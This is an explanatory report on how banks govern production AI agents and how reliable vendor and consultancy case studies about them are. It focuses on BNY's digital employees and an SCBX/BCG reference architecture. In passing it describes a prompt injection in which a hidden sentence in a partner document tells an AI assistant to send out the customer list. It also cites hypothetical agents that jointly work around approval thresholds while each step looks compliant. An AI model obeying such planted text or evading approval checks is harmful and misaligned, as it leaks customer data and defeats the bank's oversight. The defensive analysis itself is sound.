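# How banks and consultancies govern AI agents in production, and how far their case studies can be trusted

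## What is a production AI agent, and what does governing one involve?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. An agent can look up a late payment, find the wrong account number and send the correction, whereas a chatbot can only explain why the payment is late. Banks and consultancies now use agents in production, meaning in real work with real data rather than in a pilot or demonstration. Governing an agent involves deciding what it may do, keeping a record of what it did, and choosing when a person must approve its work. Firms and their technology suppliers have published many descriptions of such controls. These accounts are difficult to interpret mainly because describing a control does not show that it works.

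Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte identify three traits of agents in banking: an agent works out its own approach to a goal, it connects to tools, data and other agents, and it can act with little or no supervision. The connection to tools matters most for control, because a language model on its own only produces text. That text can change something in the bank only through a tool call, a request to another program to do something such as read a record or submit a payment. That program is usually ordinary software, so a bank can make it refuse the request, log it, or hold it until a person approves.

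### One task, four steps

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle emailed requests to change regular payments. A small company writes that its landlord has changed banks and that the monthly rent should go to a new account.

1. The agent reads the email. The language model picks out the customer, the payment and the new account number. A permission limits the agent to one shared mailbox, and the log stores the email as it arrived. The email may itself be an attack: a fraudster can pose as the customer, or plant text that the model mistakes for an instruction from the bank, a trick known as prompt injection.

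2. The agent looks up the record with a tool call to the payments database. Its credential allows it to read regular payments and nothing else, so a request for the customer's mortgage file would fail. This is least privilege, the principle that an agent gets only the access its task requires. The log gains an entry with the exact request and the exact reply.

3. The agent proposes the change, with the old account, the new account, the start date and the email as the reason. No money has moved yet. A clerk reads the proposal, perhaps phones the customer on a number already on file, and approves or rejects it. The log should hold the clerk's name, the time, the decision and what the clerk had on the screen.

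4. The agent submits the change with another tool call, this time to write to the payment system. Here the permission should be strictest: the payment system should accept the call only if it carries an approval for that exact change. If nothing but the agent's own instructions tells it to wait for the clerk, one model error can skip the clerk altogether. The log ties the submission to the approval, and someone can later establish what the agent did, on what input and with whose authority.

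The clerk in this example is what supervisors call a human in the loop, a person who approves an action before it takes effect. Morrison Foerster's law firm summary *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes this from a human on the loop, who watches the agent at work and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. In the case of a rent payment, a human on the loop who spots a fraudulent change an hour later may find that the money has gone.

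Database lookups don't each need a person's approval, so firms usually sort actions by how much harm they could do. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, says that banks need to assess what an agent is capable of and also settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, makes a similar point in a framework for its examiners. According to the OCC (2026), a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could carry more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. In the rent example, most of the danger comes from the write access in step four, however well the model reads emails.

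### Why a bank's older controls fit agents imperfectly

Banks have governed software and statistics for decades, and two of their practices are directly relevant to agents. One is model risk management, which means checking the mathematical models behind decisions such as lending. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued jointly in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that processes input data into quantitative estimates. To validate a model, reviewers examine whether its design and assumptions are sound, compare its outputs with what actually happened, and keep monitoring it in case its performance declines.

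This works well for a model that predicts loan defaults. The bank measures the gap between predicted and actual defaults on loans it made some years ago. The rent agent produces a series of actions, with no estimate to compare against an outcome, and the actions can differ between two runs on the same email. The agent can also reach a correct final result after a bad step, such as looking at another customer's record. The underlying language model often belongs to a supplier, who may change it. Morrison Foerster lists variable output and reliance on third-party or continuously updated models among the OCC's reasons for adapting the old validation routines.

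The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which a footnote describes as "novel and rapidly evolving." The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdraws the 2011 guidance that banks had been using and announces a plan to request information on how banks use AI, including agents. An opinion article in American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to sort out the concerns about agents themselves. The complaint is fair, but the gap is smaller than it sounds, because the same footnote says a bank's own risk management should guide the controls on whatever the guidance omits. The guidance was also never binding, and the Federal Reserve states that non-compliance with it will not bring supervisory criticism. The OCC's framework for examiners, which does cover agents, followed in November.

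The other habit is to control access through logins, on the assumption that a person uses each one. An employee with a login also has a manager, some training and a job to lose. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a paid-for article on the trade site Risk.net, contrasts people at work, who respond to incentives, use their judgement and face consequences for mistakes, with agents, which have only instructions, access to certain data and tools, and a log of their activity.

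If the rent agent ran on the clerk's login, it could do everything the clerk may do, which is far more than the task requires, and the records would attribute the agent's actions to the clerk. The usual remedy is to give the agent its own login or credential, called an agent identity, so that the bank can limit the agent's actions and tell them apart from a person's. Goss and colleagues recommend unique agent IDs, tamper-proof logs of tool use, and permissions that expire. BNY, a large US bank, has even given bundles of agents a login and a human manager, and calls them digital employees.

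Giving an agent a separate login leaves some risks in place. Access rules check one action at a time, and Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent can take an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal, and the resulting weakness may be hard to spot in real time. Goss and colleagues offer a hypothetical case in which several agents together learn to work around approval thresholds while each step still looks compliant. People also split payments to avoid thresholds, but a bank can interview and dismiss a person, and its rules depend on that more than their wording shows. Responsibility is also harder to assign. Participants in the Risk.net discussion noted that when a process involves identity checks, fraud signals and client messages, a failure may not fall within any one application or under any one executive.

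### Who checks, and what counts as evidence

Banks divide control into three lines of defence. The first is the business unit that uses the agent and is responsible for its results. The second is the risk and compliance function, which sets the rules and challenges the business on how it applies them. The third is internal audit, which independently checks whether the other two do their jobs. For statistical models, the Federal Reserve says that auditors evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff carry out its policies, generally without repeating the validation.

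Risk staff and auditors, the second and third lines of defence, may not know which agents there are to check. Employees can now build small automated workflows for themselves, and practitioners quoted in *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* doubted that these two groups could see them all. One described a widening gap between formal governance and what people do at work.

When auditors examine a control, they assess its design and operation separately. Design effectiveness means that the control would meet its purpose if it ran as described. Operating effectiveness means that tests show it did run as described over a period. Suppose a shop requires two employees to count the till together every night and both sign the slip. An auditor can judge the design by reading the rule, because two counters would notice missing cash unless they were stealing it together. To judge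 the operation, the auditor has to compare the signatures on slips from, say, forty nights across the year with the staff rota. If the second signer had already gone home on nine of those nights, the control was well designed but did not consistently operate as described. Employees can also consistently follow a rule that doesn't meet its purpose.

In the rent example, "a clerk approves every change of account" describes how the control is designed. Evidence that this happens in practice would be a sample of real changes over several months, each approved before it was submitted. But the approvals could all be in place even if a clerk spent only four seconds on each of three hundred changes a day, and Goss and colleagues name rubber-stamping in high-volume work as a risk. A tester would therefore also want to know how often clerks reject or correct a proposal, and whether they catch false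 requests planted as a test. The OCC uses the word "assurance" for evidence that controls over an agent continue to operate effectively, and groups testing, documentation, supplier risk and internal audit under it.

### Who writes the public accounts

Almost nobody outside a firm can run such tests, so outsiders depend on what people choose to publish, and each kind of author has something to gain.

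Suppliers publish material to sell their products. This is usually a vendor-reported case study, an account of a deployment that the customer has usually approved. Suppliers also sponsor events and articles. For example, i2c sponsored American Banker's web seminar *Are you still 'piloting' agentic AI?* (2026). The rest of the title tells bankers that their competitors aren't, but the seminar's description says that very few banks have agents in production.

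The firm that uses the agent knows far more than its supplier, since it holds the logs and the complaints. But it also wants investors and recruits to see it as modern and supervisors to see it as careful, and it has legal reasons to keep quiet about failures. Its knowledge is also limited. In a UK survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 81% of firms said they rely mainly on suppliers' assurances about the safety of third-party AI systems, and only 24% claimed a deep understanding of those systems. A bank that describes a control may therefore be repeating what its supplier told it.

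Analysts and consultancies have the advantage of seeing many firms, but many of them also sell help with the problems they describe. The Deloitte article recommends new roles, new training and wider risk frameworks, all of which a bank might hire a consultancy to set up. The advice may well be sound, but a firm that sells this help is unlikely to conclude that banks need less of it.

Journalists are not selling the bank a product, and they can talk to people who would never appear in a case study. But they need a story and often cannot name their sources. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) relies on six people familiar with the matter, whom readers cannot question. Readers also cannot rely on a publication's name to tell journalism from paid-for content. Risk.net publishes its own journalists' reporting, but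 it also published the paid-for article on governing AI execution, which came out of a discussion it held in collaboration with Cisco, a technology supplier.

Supervisors can demand records that nobody else sees, and they sell nothing, but they do have policies to advance. The OCC states in its framework that it supports the reasonable adoption of AI by banks, in line with a presidential order. Supervisors also rarely publish what they found at a named bank, so they add the least to the public record of individual firms even though they are the best-informed readers of the logs.

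### How common agents are in banks

The highest recent figure comes from that UK survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that relays the *Financial Times*, 80% of responding firms have deployed AI agents and 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades on its own. About 100 firms completed the whole survey questionnaire, and their answers are self-reported.

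Other surveys give much lower numbers. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Cambridge, found 52% of industry respondents in "active adoption" of agents, with financial technology companies at 57% and traditional institutions at 45%, but only 23% of respondents had moved beyond pilots. Deloitte put at least moderate adoption in financial services at 21%, with 71% of firms planning to deploy agents within two years and 23% reporting a mature way of governing them. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* reports a survey of bankers, commissioned by the supplier SoundHound AI, in which 18% were actively deploying agents and another 33% were testing them. In all three surveys, roughly a fifth of firms were past the pilot stage. Marous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, similarly found that nearly all the institutions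 he surveyed were doing something with agents, but only a small fraction had put them into production.

Some of the gap between a fifth and 80% must come from who answered and from timing, since the UK survey appeared in late October and the Cambridge one in April. Loose counting probably explains much of the rest. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports that 86% of firms in the UK survey use some form of AI. If that figure and the 80% for agents have the same base, more than nine in ten firms that use AI say they have deployed agents, which is hard to believe on a strict definition of an agent.

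Adoption figures for agents can include pilots and different kinds of software. A news item from Cambridge Judge Business School, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the same 52% as "already experimenting" with agents. The OCC's "rules-based agent" need not contain a language model, and some firms may count an assistant that drafts emails on request and never changes a record. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of AI adoption with caution because there is no clear definition. The 2% in the UK survey is probably more useful, because it concerns what firms let their agents do, although each firm decided for itself what counted as high autonomy.

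## What has BNY reported about its digital employees?

BNY is the best-documented case of a single bank with agents in production. It is a custody bank, which holds securities and moves money for other institutions. Microsoft reported in a May 2026 case study that BNY has $59.4 trillion of assets in its care and handles $2.5 trillion in transactions a day. Schwartz noted in *Banking on AI* (2025) that BNY is freer than most banks to try out AI because it mostly serves institutions and holds no credit card or mortgage data. But its payments are very large, and Microsoft says one misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer.

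Most of the detail about BNY's controls comes from companies that sell to it. Microsoft supplies cloud computing and the Copilot assistant, which roughly half of BNY's workforce is licensed to use. OpenAI, which supplies some of the language models, published its own case study in December 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The two firms were already partners when it was published, and in July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, was joining OpenAI's boards. Sarthak Pattanaik, who runs AI at BNY, declined to give Schwartz specifics on how the partnership differs from BNY's dealings with other model suppliers.

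BNY itself has published less detail. Its October 2025 article, *AI In the Next Phase*, briefly covers governance, listing topics such as data usage, fairness and "technical guardrails" without explaining how any of them works. A legal notice at the end says that BNY has not independently verified the information. Such notices are boilerplate, but this one is odd because the article is about BNY's own operations. BNY's *Technology & Innovation* page refers readers to OpenAI's case study for more on its approach. OpenAI, Microsoft and most of the press coverage rely on interviews with BNY executives, so agreement between these accounts is weak evidence that they are right.

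### The platform

In 2023 BNY had separate AI projects in offices around the world, and some took up to 18 months to develop. *How BNY's new AI tool Eliza is minting an army* (del Castillo, 2024) reports that Vince told Pattanaik to merge them into one centrally controlled platform. That platform, Eliza, lets staff build agents using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

BNY uses Eliza for three kinds of software, which are easy to confuse when reading its figures. The first is small agents that employees build for their own work. OpenAI reports that 20,000 employees were building them in December 2025. The second is what BNY calls AI solutions, tools for a department or the whole bank, such as an assistant for reviewing contracts. The third is digital employees, which have the most independence. Microsoft describes each one as a "super agent" made up of several agents, with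 a login, an avatar, an employee number and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

OpenAI reports that BNY staff write prompts, choose models, and build and share agents inside Eliza, so the bank can set permissions and collect logs in one place. This would partly address a worry practitioners raised in the Risk.net discussion, that risk staff can't see all the small workflows employees build for themselves. But tens of thousands of employees also have Copilot, and a smaller group is experimenting with ChatGPT Enterprise. Neither supplier explains whether Eliza's controls cover work done in those products.

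### From idea to working agent

OpenAI names three groups that review new uses of AI at BNY. The data use review board has specialists in areas such as cybersecurity, privacy, intellectual property and supplier relationships. An AI release board, with similar teams and some extra ones, reviews each project again before it goes into production. The Enterprise AI Council, a senior body above both boards, hears from the data use review board daily and evaluates cases that are novel or could have a large impact.

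Microsoft describes the same process as a flowchart, displayed at BNY's headquarters, with sixteen steps between an idea and a working agent, including review boards, compliance gates and model risk evaluations. BNY therefore seems to apply some form of model risk management to agents, although the US guidance of April 2026 excludes them. Microsoft doesn't list all the steps or explain which ones a low-risk agent can skip.

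A review process is hard to judge from its number of steps. It would be more useful to know how many proposals the boards have rejected, how many they sent back for changes, and how long a typical proposal takes. Watt Wanapha, a deputy general counsel at BNY, told OpenAI that good governance has let the bank move much more quickly. That could be true because Eliza settles routine questions about security and access in advance, leaving the boards to concentrate on the hard ones. It would also be true if the boards approved nearly everything. Rejection figures would help to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI gives none.

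The boards may also have to handle many more proposals. BNY is exploring a tool that would let any employee record a workflow, have Eliza map it, and get draft instructions for a new digital worker. Microsoft says this takes about an hour, down from weeks. BNY's head of talent is separately developing a "Digital Employee Agency", a formal process for deciding whether a job needs a person, a contractor or a digital employee. This would filter some proposals, but its stated goal is to remove friction.

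### What a digital employee can reach

The clearest description of what BNY's digital employees can access comes from its chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. As Bousquette reported in *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (2025), BNY had created two types of digital employee, which it calls personas, one to fix vulnerabilities in code and the other to validate payment instructions. Each persona could exist in a few dozen copies, and BNY assigned each copy to work narrowly within one team so that none had broad access to the company's information.

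This is a sensible use of least privilege. If an attacker took over one copy, the damage should be limited to what that team's copy can reach. How well the design works depends on settings that nobody outside BNY can see. The digital employees use the same applications as people do, so each application has to give the agent's login narrower rights than a typical employee's. The only evidence in Bousquette's article is Russell's assurance. Bousquette paraphrased her on the point about broad access, but a month later HR Grapevine's *BNY Mellon gives agentic AI 'staff' logins & human managers* presented the Journal's wording as a direct quotation from Russell.

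The digital employees' access has also grown since that interview. In June 2025 they had no email accounts, though Russell said they soon would. By October they had email addresses, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*. Microsoft's case study describes a digital employee that handles payment inquiries. When a fund manager emails to ask why a transfer hasn't settled, the agent reads the message, judges its urgency, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply for a human manager to review. Reading email from outside the bank exposes an agent to prompt injection, and an agent that draws on several systems could leak more data. The manager's review protects against a bad reply, but it doesn't limit which records the agent looks up beforehand.

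BNY applies a different limit to the small agents that employees build. At first, only the person who built an agent could use it, but certain teams and roles can now share theirs with up to ten colleagues. The cap limits how many people a faulty agent can mislead, but not what it can do for each of them. OpenAI also reports that one team's agent often becomes the foundation for another's. If teams copy agents, a mistake in the original could reach far more than ten people, unless BNY counts copies towards the cap or reviews them again.

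Eliza has much wider access than a payment agent. Vince told Axios, for *AI in the C-suite* (2026), that Eliza reads his calendar, emails and documents to plan his day. It also connects to the system that collects colleagues' feedback on each employee, and uses that feedback to adjust its daily coaching. So the narrow access that Russell described applies to BNY's digital employees, but not to all of its AI.

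### How much they do alone

BNY's executives describe the independence of digital employees differently. LEADERS's *Jayee Koffey BNY*, a January 2026 interview with a BNY executive, calls them "autonomous AI agents." In Business Chief's *BNY CEO*, Vince says that a digital employee shows the person responsible that it has done three-quarters of the work. In May 2026, IT Brief New Zealand published a statement by Russell about digital employees that BNY builds with Claude, a model from Anthropic, another BNY supplier. She said that they "work the case end to end."

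The examples fit Vince's version best. The payment agent submits its corrections to a person, the inquiry agent queues its drafts for a manager, and the coding agent passes each fix to a manager for approval. These examples cover only three jobs, though. Microsoft says digital employees also work on reconciliation, anomaly detection and quality assurance, but does not say where a person approves the result.

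Some of the work involves too many items for a person to check each one. Microsoft credits digital employees with helping BNY process more than 500,000 check images a day. At ten seconds per image, reviewing them all would take more than 170 full-time reviewers. BNY presumably has people look at only some of the images, perhaps those that are hard for the software to read, but Microsoft doesn't describe how BNY chooses them.

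### The payment agent, step by step

BNY's payments team used to make thousands of manual corrections a day, to fix missing country codes, malformed addresses and garbled routing details. It had tried older automation software, which follows a fixed script through each screen. Rachel Lewis, who oversees the digital employees in payments, told Microsoft that maintaining those scripts took so much effort that people were effectively doing two jobs. In spring 2025 her team and BNY's engineers built a digital employee for one narrow part of the work:

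1. The agent reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment.
2. It sends the address to a mapping service through a tool call, to find out, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia.
3. It validates the country code against the result.
4. It submits the corrected payment to a person for review.

This is a good job for an agent because the output is small and a reviewer can check it against the address in a few seconds. Most mistakes should be visible, at least when the address includes a postcode or a region. Addresses that match more than one place are harder. Microsoft doesn't explain whether the agent refers these to a person or picks the most likely country and submits it like any other correction. If it picks one, the reviewer may not know there was any doubt.

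Microsoft's description also doesn't make clear what enforces step 4. As in the rent example, it could be the payment system or only the agent's own instructions.

Lewis says that validations which used to take five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds, a cut of at least 90%. If the 30 seconds include the human review, the reviewer has less than half a minute for each payment. At 30 seconds each, a thousand payments would take one person a little over eight hours. That may be enough time to check a country code, but Goss and colleagues expect rubber-stamping in this kind of high-volume work. If the 30 seconds cover only the agent's part, the total time also depends on how long a correction waits for a reviewer, which Microsoft doesn't report.

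Microsoft also reports that open investigations in payments fell by nearly 80%. This is the closest thing to a quality measure in any of the accounts, because a wrong country code is likely to cause a delay or complaint that somebody has to investigate. If the agent often made mistakes that reviewers missed, the number of investigations should have gone up. But the number of open investigations also falls when staff close cases faster, and the inquiry agent was speeding up that work. Most of the backlog could therefore have disappeared even if BNY had just as many problem payments as before. Microsoft gives neither the starting number nor the period. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) repeated the figure in October, but it cited Microsoft's case study, so it isn't a second measurement.

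### How many there are, and what they save

The reported number of digital employees has risen steadily. Bousquette wrote of dozens in June 2025. In October, Vince told analysts that BNY had more than 100, according to American Banker's *BNY moves quickly to adopt AI solutions, platforms*. The CNBC article *America's oldest bank spends billions on tech* gave 134 in February 2026. American Banker's *BNY CEO says AI is a jobs creator, not a destroyer* (2026) reported about 140 by 31 March, and Microsoft gave "nearly 140" in May.

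These figures may count many copies of a few designs. In June 2025 the dozens of digital employees were copies of two personas. In an article later that year, BNY said that its digital employees have "distinct personas", which suggests more variety, but neither BNY nor its suppliers have said how many different designs there are. If all 140 were separate designs, each would need its own set of tests, whereas copies of a few designs would need far fewer sets but would share the same faults.

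It is also unclear how many AI solutions BNY has in production. American Banker reports that BNY had about 220 "in development" at the end of March, while PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* describes the 220 as "in production." BNY had reported 117 in production six months earlier, so either description could be right. The difference is important for assessing controls, because software in development may never have handled a real payment.

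BNY's most clearly specified saving comes from its contract review assistant, which is an AI solution rather than a digital employee. OpenAI reports that the assistant cuts legal review from four hours to one, across more than 3,000 vendor agreements a year. Three hours on each of 3,000 agreements comes to 9,000 hours a year, or the work of four or five full-time lawyers at 2,000 hours each. The saving is real but small for a bank with about 47,000 employees. The estimate assumes that the average agreement used to take four hours and that lawyers use the assistant on all of them. The assistant compares each agreement with BNY's standards and with regulatory requirements, but OpenAI reports no test of whether the faster review is as good. The obvious test would be to have lawyers review a sample without the assistant and count the problem clauses that each method misses.

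### The responses that reviewers sent back

Microsoft's case study gives one example of the human check in operation. The team behind the payments digital employee noticed that reviewers were sending back some of its responses. Microsoft says this was "not because they were wrong" but because of habits the reviewers had formed under the old process. The team dealt with it as it would with a new hire, through "coaching, recalibration, retraining."

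This explanation may well be correct. People who have repaired payments by hand for years have their own ways of doing it. They might reject a correct country code because the agent left out a note they used to write, which would waste time without making the payment any safer.

The reviewers may instead have been doing their job. Experienced staff can often tell that something is off before they can explain why. They may know that a certain client's addresses are unreliable, or want evidence for a code even when it turns out to be right. The team that built the agent would naturally see such objections as habit, since it had designed the new process and judged the responses by its own definition of "wrong." The team could have misread the rejections without anyone being dishonest.

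Microsoft's wording also leaves unclear whether the team retrained the agent or its reviewers. The comparison with a new hire suggests it was the agent, but the habits were the reviewers'. If the team changed the agent to suit its reviewers, for instance by having it show the full address beside the code, the check was as strong as before. If the team instead taught reviewers to send back fewer responses, and some of their objections had been sound, it weakened the check. The approval figures would have improved in both cases.

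BNY could settle the question with a fairly simple test. Suppose the agent submits 10,000 corrections in a month and reviewers reject 400. The bank mixes those 400 with 400 approved ones and asks people outside the payments team to work out the right country for each, without telling them which were rejected. If 4 corrections in each group are wrong, the reviewers were no better than chance at picking out errors, and habit is the likely explanation. If 80 of the rejected corrections are wrong and only 4 of the approved ones are, the reviewers were catching real mistakes.

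The same test would show how many errors the reviewers miss. Four errors in 400 approved corrections, or 1%, would mean about 96 errors among all 9,600 approvals. In this made-up case, reviewers would have caught 80 of about 176 errors, fewer than half, even though they were clearly paying attention. The bank could also compare the months before and after the retraining. Microsoft's explanation would be supported if reviewers sent back fewer responses and other banks returned no more payments than before, but a rise in returned payments would count against it.

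### The missing results

BNY probably has some of this data already. According to Microsoft, the people who manage digital employees watch a live dashboard that shows the volume of work, the time it takes, missed transactions and "approval outcomes." The approval outcomes should be enough to calculate an override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, but neither Microsoft nor any of the other accounts gives one.

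None of the accounts gives an error rate either. Measuring one would take more work, because someone has to determine the right answer for a sample of cases, including ones that reviewers approved. The accounts also describe no incidents, such as a payment that went to the wrong country or an agent that opened records it didn't need. With more than 100 digital employees working for months, there probably were incidents that BNY and its suppliers didn't want to include.

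BNY also hasn't reported any results from tests of the controls. Michael Demissie, its head of applied AI, comes closest to doing so in *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, a blog post by Forrester, a research firm that considers the programme a success. He says that every action a digital employee performs is "fully auditable" and that BNY logs the rationale. An auditor could therefore use the logs to check whether a person approved each correction before the payment went out, but Demissie doesn't say whether an auditor has done so.

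## How do firms decide what an agent may do on its own?

Firms usually decide this through tiered permissions, which sort an agent's possible actions by risk into those it may take alone, those that need approval and those that are forbidden. Tiers restrict what an agent can do with the records it reaches, unlike BNY's narrow scopes, which restrict the records a digital employee can reach in the first place.

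The usual tiers form a ladder. For an agent that deals with late loan repayments, it might look like this:

| Kind of action | Example | Typical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up the balance and the last payment | The agent acts alone, within a set group of records |
| Draft | Write a reply that waits in a queue | The agent acts alone |
| Reversible change | Move the case to another team | The agent acts alone, and staff check a sample |
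| Irreversible or outward action | Send the reply, change the repayment plan, move money | A person approves first, or the bank forbids it |

*The Agent is the Easy Part* (Tang, Grimond and colleagues, 2026) divides the top of the ladder more finely. It ranks contacting a customer as less serious than changing a repayment plan, which is less serious than moving money. It recommends classifying every action by how much damage it can do and how easily the bank can undo it. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) wrote the paper with people from SCBX, the Thai financial group that owns Siam Commercial Bank.

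### Placing an action on the ladder

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how soon someone notices it. If an agent saves the wrong phone number for a customer, staff can restore the old one in seconds. But if a fraudster has already used the new number to receive a security code and empty the account, restoring the old number won't bring the money back. Changing a phone number therefore belongs higher on the ladder than moving work to another internal queue, even though the software can reverse both.

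The phone number example also shows why ranking actions one at a time isn't enough. An agent that may both change contact details and reset passwords can give someone else control of an account in two steps, each of which might look routine. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for IT auditors, says in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) that auditors of agents have to test the whole sequence of actions, including unexpected paths.

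The other common factors are how much money is involved, who is affected and how sensitive the data is. A £20 fee matters more to a customer who can't pay the rent than to a large company. Sensitive data can put even read-only access in a higher tier, since a bank can't undo a leak of the medical reasons behind its customers' missed payments. It seems safest to let the worst factor decide the tier. If a bank averaged the factors, the small amount of a payment could offset the fact that it can't be reversed. Tang and colleagues similarly argue that the worst outcome matters more than the average one.

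Some firms might prefer to sort whole workflows, rather than individual actions, into tiers. Practitioners quoted in *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* wanted a stricter standard for customer interaction, regulated reporting, trading support, financial crime decisions and any workflow with the right to execute. Sorting by workflow is easier to administer when a bank has hundreds of them, but the tiers can go out of date. The same practitioners described how a tool may start as research support, become a recurring workflow and end up shaping operational decisions. Staff may not think to move it to a stricter tier as its use changes.

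Firms can also loosen a tier deliberately. Tang and colleagues would let reversible, low-stakes actions run unattended from the first day. Irreversible actions that affect customers would start with a person committing each one and gain freedom "only as the evidence comes in." They don't specify how much evidence is enough, and actions that the agent repeats often would need a lot. If a bank checks 300 similar actions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 actions a day, that would mean about ten errors daily. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the bank would need to check about 30,000 actions without finding an error.

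An agent's track record can become less relevant when the agent changes. Thirty thousand actions without a problem by last year's model are only partial evidence of how this year's model will behave. Dimitriadis advises firms to reassess their controls when they update a model, connect a new tool, change a prompt or broaden an agent's mandate, with more effort for riskier changes.

### Instructed limits and enforced limits

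A bank can write "never refund more than £100" in the agent's instructions, the text the language model receives with each task. Or it can program the refund software to reject any request above £100. The two limits look identical in a policy document, but only the software limit still holds when the model makes a mistake or someone manipulates it.

Instructions influence what a model produces but don't guarantee it. If a model follows the refund instruction 99.9% of the time, an agent that handles 10,000 refund requests over £100 each day would break the rule about ten times daily. Tang and colleagues describe teams that respond to such errors by adding "NEVER do X" in capitals. They say this doesn't work because a model doesn't weigh emphasis as a person does. Their rule of thumb is to write logic as code if you can draw it as a flowchart.

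Manipulation is a bigger problem, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. The Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, describes a prompt injection in which a document from a business partner contains a hidden sentence telling an AI assistant to send the customer list to an outside address. An extra instruction to ignore such commands may fail, because the model receives it as text, just like the attacker's sentence. 이 therefore recommends that the system itself restrict which data the assistant can open and where it can send anything, so that an assistant without access to the customer list can't send it even if it follows the hidden instruction.

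A limit is enforced only if the agent can neither change it nor get the same result another way, such as through a second login that writes directly to the payments database. The software must also check the facts itself. If a refund program accepts any request marked "approved", and the agent fills in that field, the limit still depends on the model.

Banks can't enforce everything this way. Software can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't easily test whether an explanation was fair or a judgement sound. *How Retail Banks Can Put AI Agents to Work* (Riemer, Pauly and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwriting agent that makes every tool call correctly and stays within its permissions, but reaches an unsafe conclusion because it concentrates on the applicant's income and never assesses their credit history. In the process the paper proposes, the agent only writes a summary of the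 application, while the bank's existing models still assess the credit risk and a person reviews the result. A mistake in the agent's plan should then affect only the summary and not the loan, provided the reviewer notices what the summary leaves out.

In the same paper, a joint initiative of BCG and OpenAI, Riemer and colleagues recommend that banks enforce identity, permissions and data rules in one layer of software that every AI application must pass through. BNY's Eliza platform seems to follow a similar idea. With a shared layer, teams don't each have to write their own checks, and staff can cut off a faulty agent in one place. But a mistake in the shared rules would affect every agent. Riemer and colleagues name no bank that has built such a layer, so their paper gives no evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

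### SCBX: the agent proposes and the system commits

Tang and colleagues build their whole design around enforced limits. In their terms, a "probabilistic core", the language model, works inside a "deterministic boundary" of ordinary code. The model can talk, plan and propose, and the code decides what it may do and carries out what the bank has approved. Their main example is a call to a customer who has missed a payment because their salary is late. The steps below put together what they say about it in different parts of the paper:

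1. Before the call, the software checks whether the customer has already paid, filed a complaint or been flagged for hardship. If so, the agent cannot dial. The check has to use live data, because with last night's records the agent might call someone who paid an hour ago.

2. The agent verifies the customer's identity, explains the debt and negotiates. It might suggest a payment from savings before fees build up. The language model does most of its work here.

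3. The agent proposes a payment plan from a small set that the bank has approved. It has no authority over eligibility, fee waivers or settlements.

4. The software checks the proposal against the bank's policy, and the customer's promise to pay against the live account. If the stakes are high enough, a person also has to approve.

5. A separate program, which the paper calls a controlled adapter, writes the plan to the bank's core system.

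6. The core system returns a receipt. Only then may the agent tell the customer that the plan is in place.

In the paper's harder version of the call, the customer's mother is in hospital, the customer has already broken one promise to pay, and the only payment date they can manage falls outside the bank's policy. The agent keeps talking, but the software sends the case down a hardship path and, where the rules require it, passes it to a person along with the details already gathered.

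The software can detect the broken promise and the late date without help, because both are in structured records. It can't take the hospital into account unless the model recognises what the customer said and passes it on. If the customer mentions the illness only in passing and then agrees to a date that policy allows but they can't afford, every check in the software could pass. So even in this design, protecting a vulnerable customer depends partly on the model's judgement.

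Speech creates another gap. Tang and colleagues argue that a bank can let an agent contact all its customers only because the agent "cannot promise the wrong thing or contact the wrong person." The software does control whom the agent calls, apart from errors in the data, but a spoken promise reaches the customer without passing through the core system. Tang and colleagues discuss an agent that says "your plan is accepted" just before the core system rejects the plan. They say the bank should then hold back contradictory messages, send the case to a person and record how staff put it right. That would repair some of the damage afterwards. A bank could also have ordinary software read out the confirmation in fixed words once the receipt arrives, though the model could still imply a promise earlier in the call.

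The authors acknowledge that rules in code don't prevent failures from wrong data, defective code, integration errors or weak policy, but they say much less about results. They call their design a reference architecture, meaning a template for others to build from. They say the pattern "survives in production", but they identify no system that uses it and don't report how many calls an agent has handled or how many proposals the software has blocked. They examined several thousand collections and servicing calls to show that performance varied between callers, but didn't use them to test the controls.

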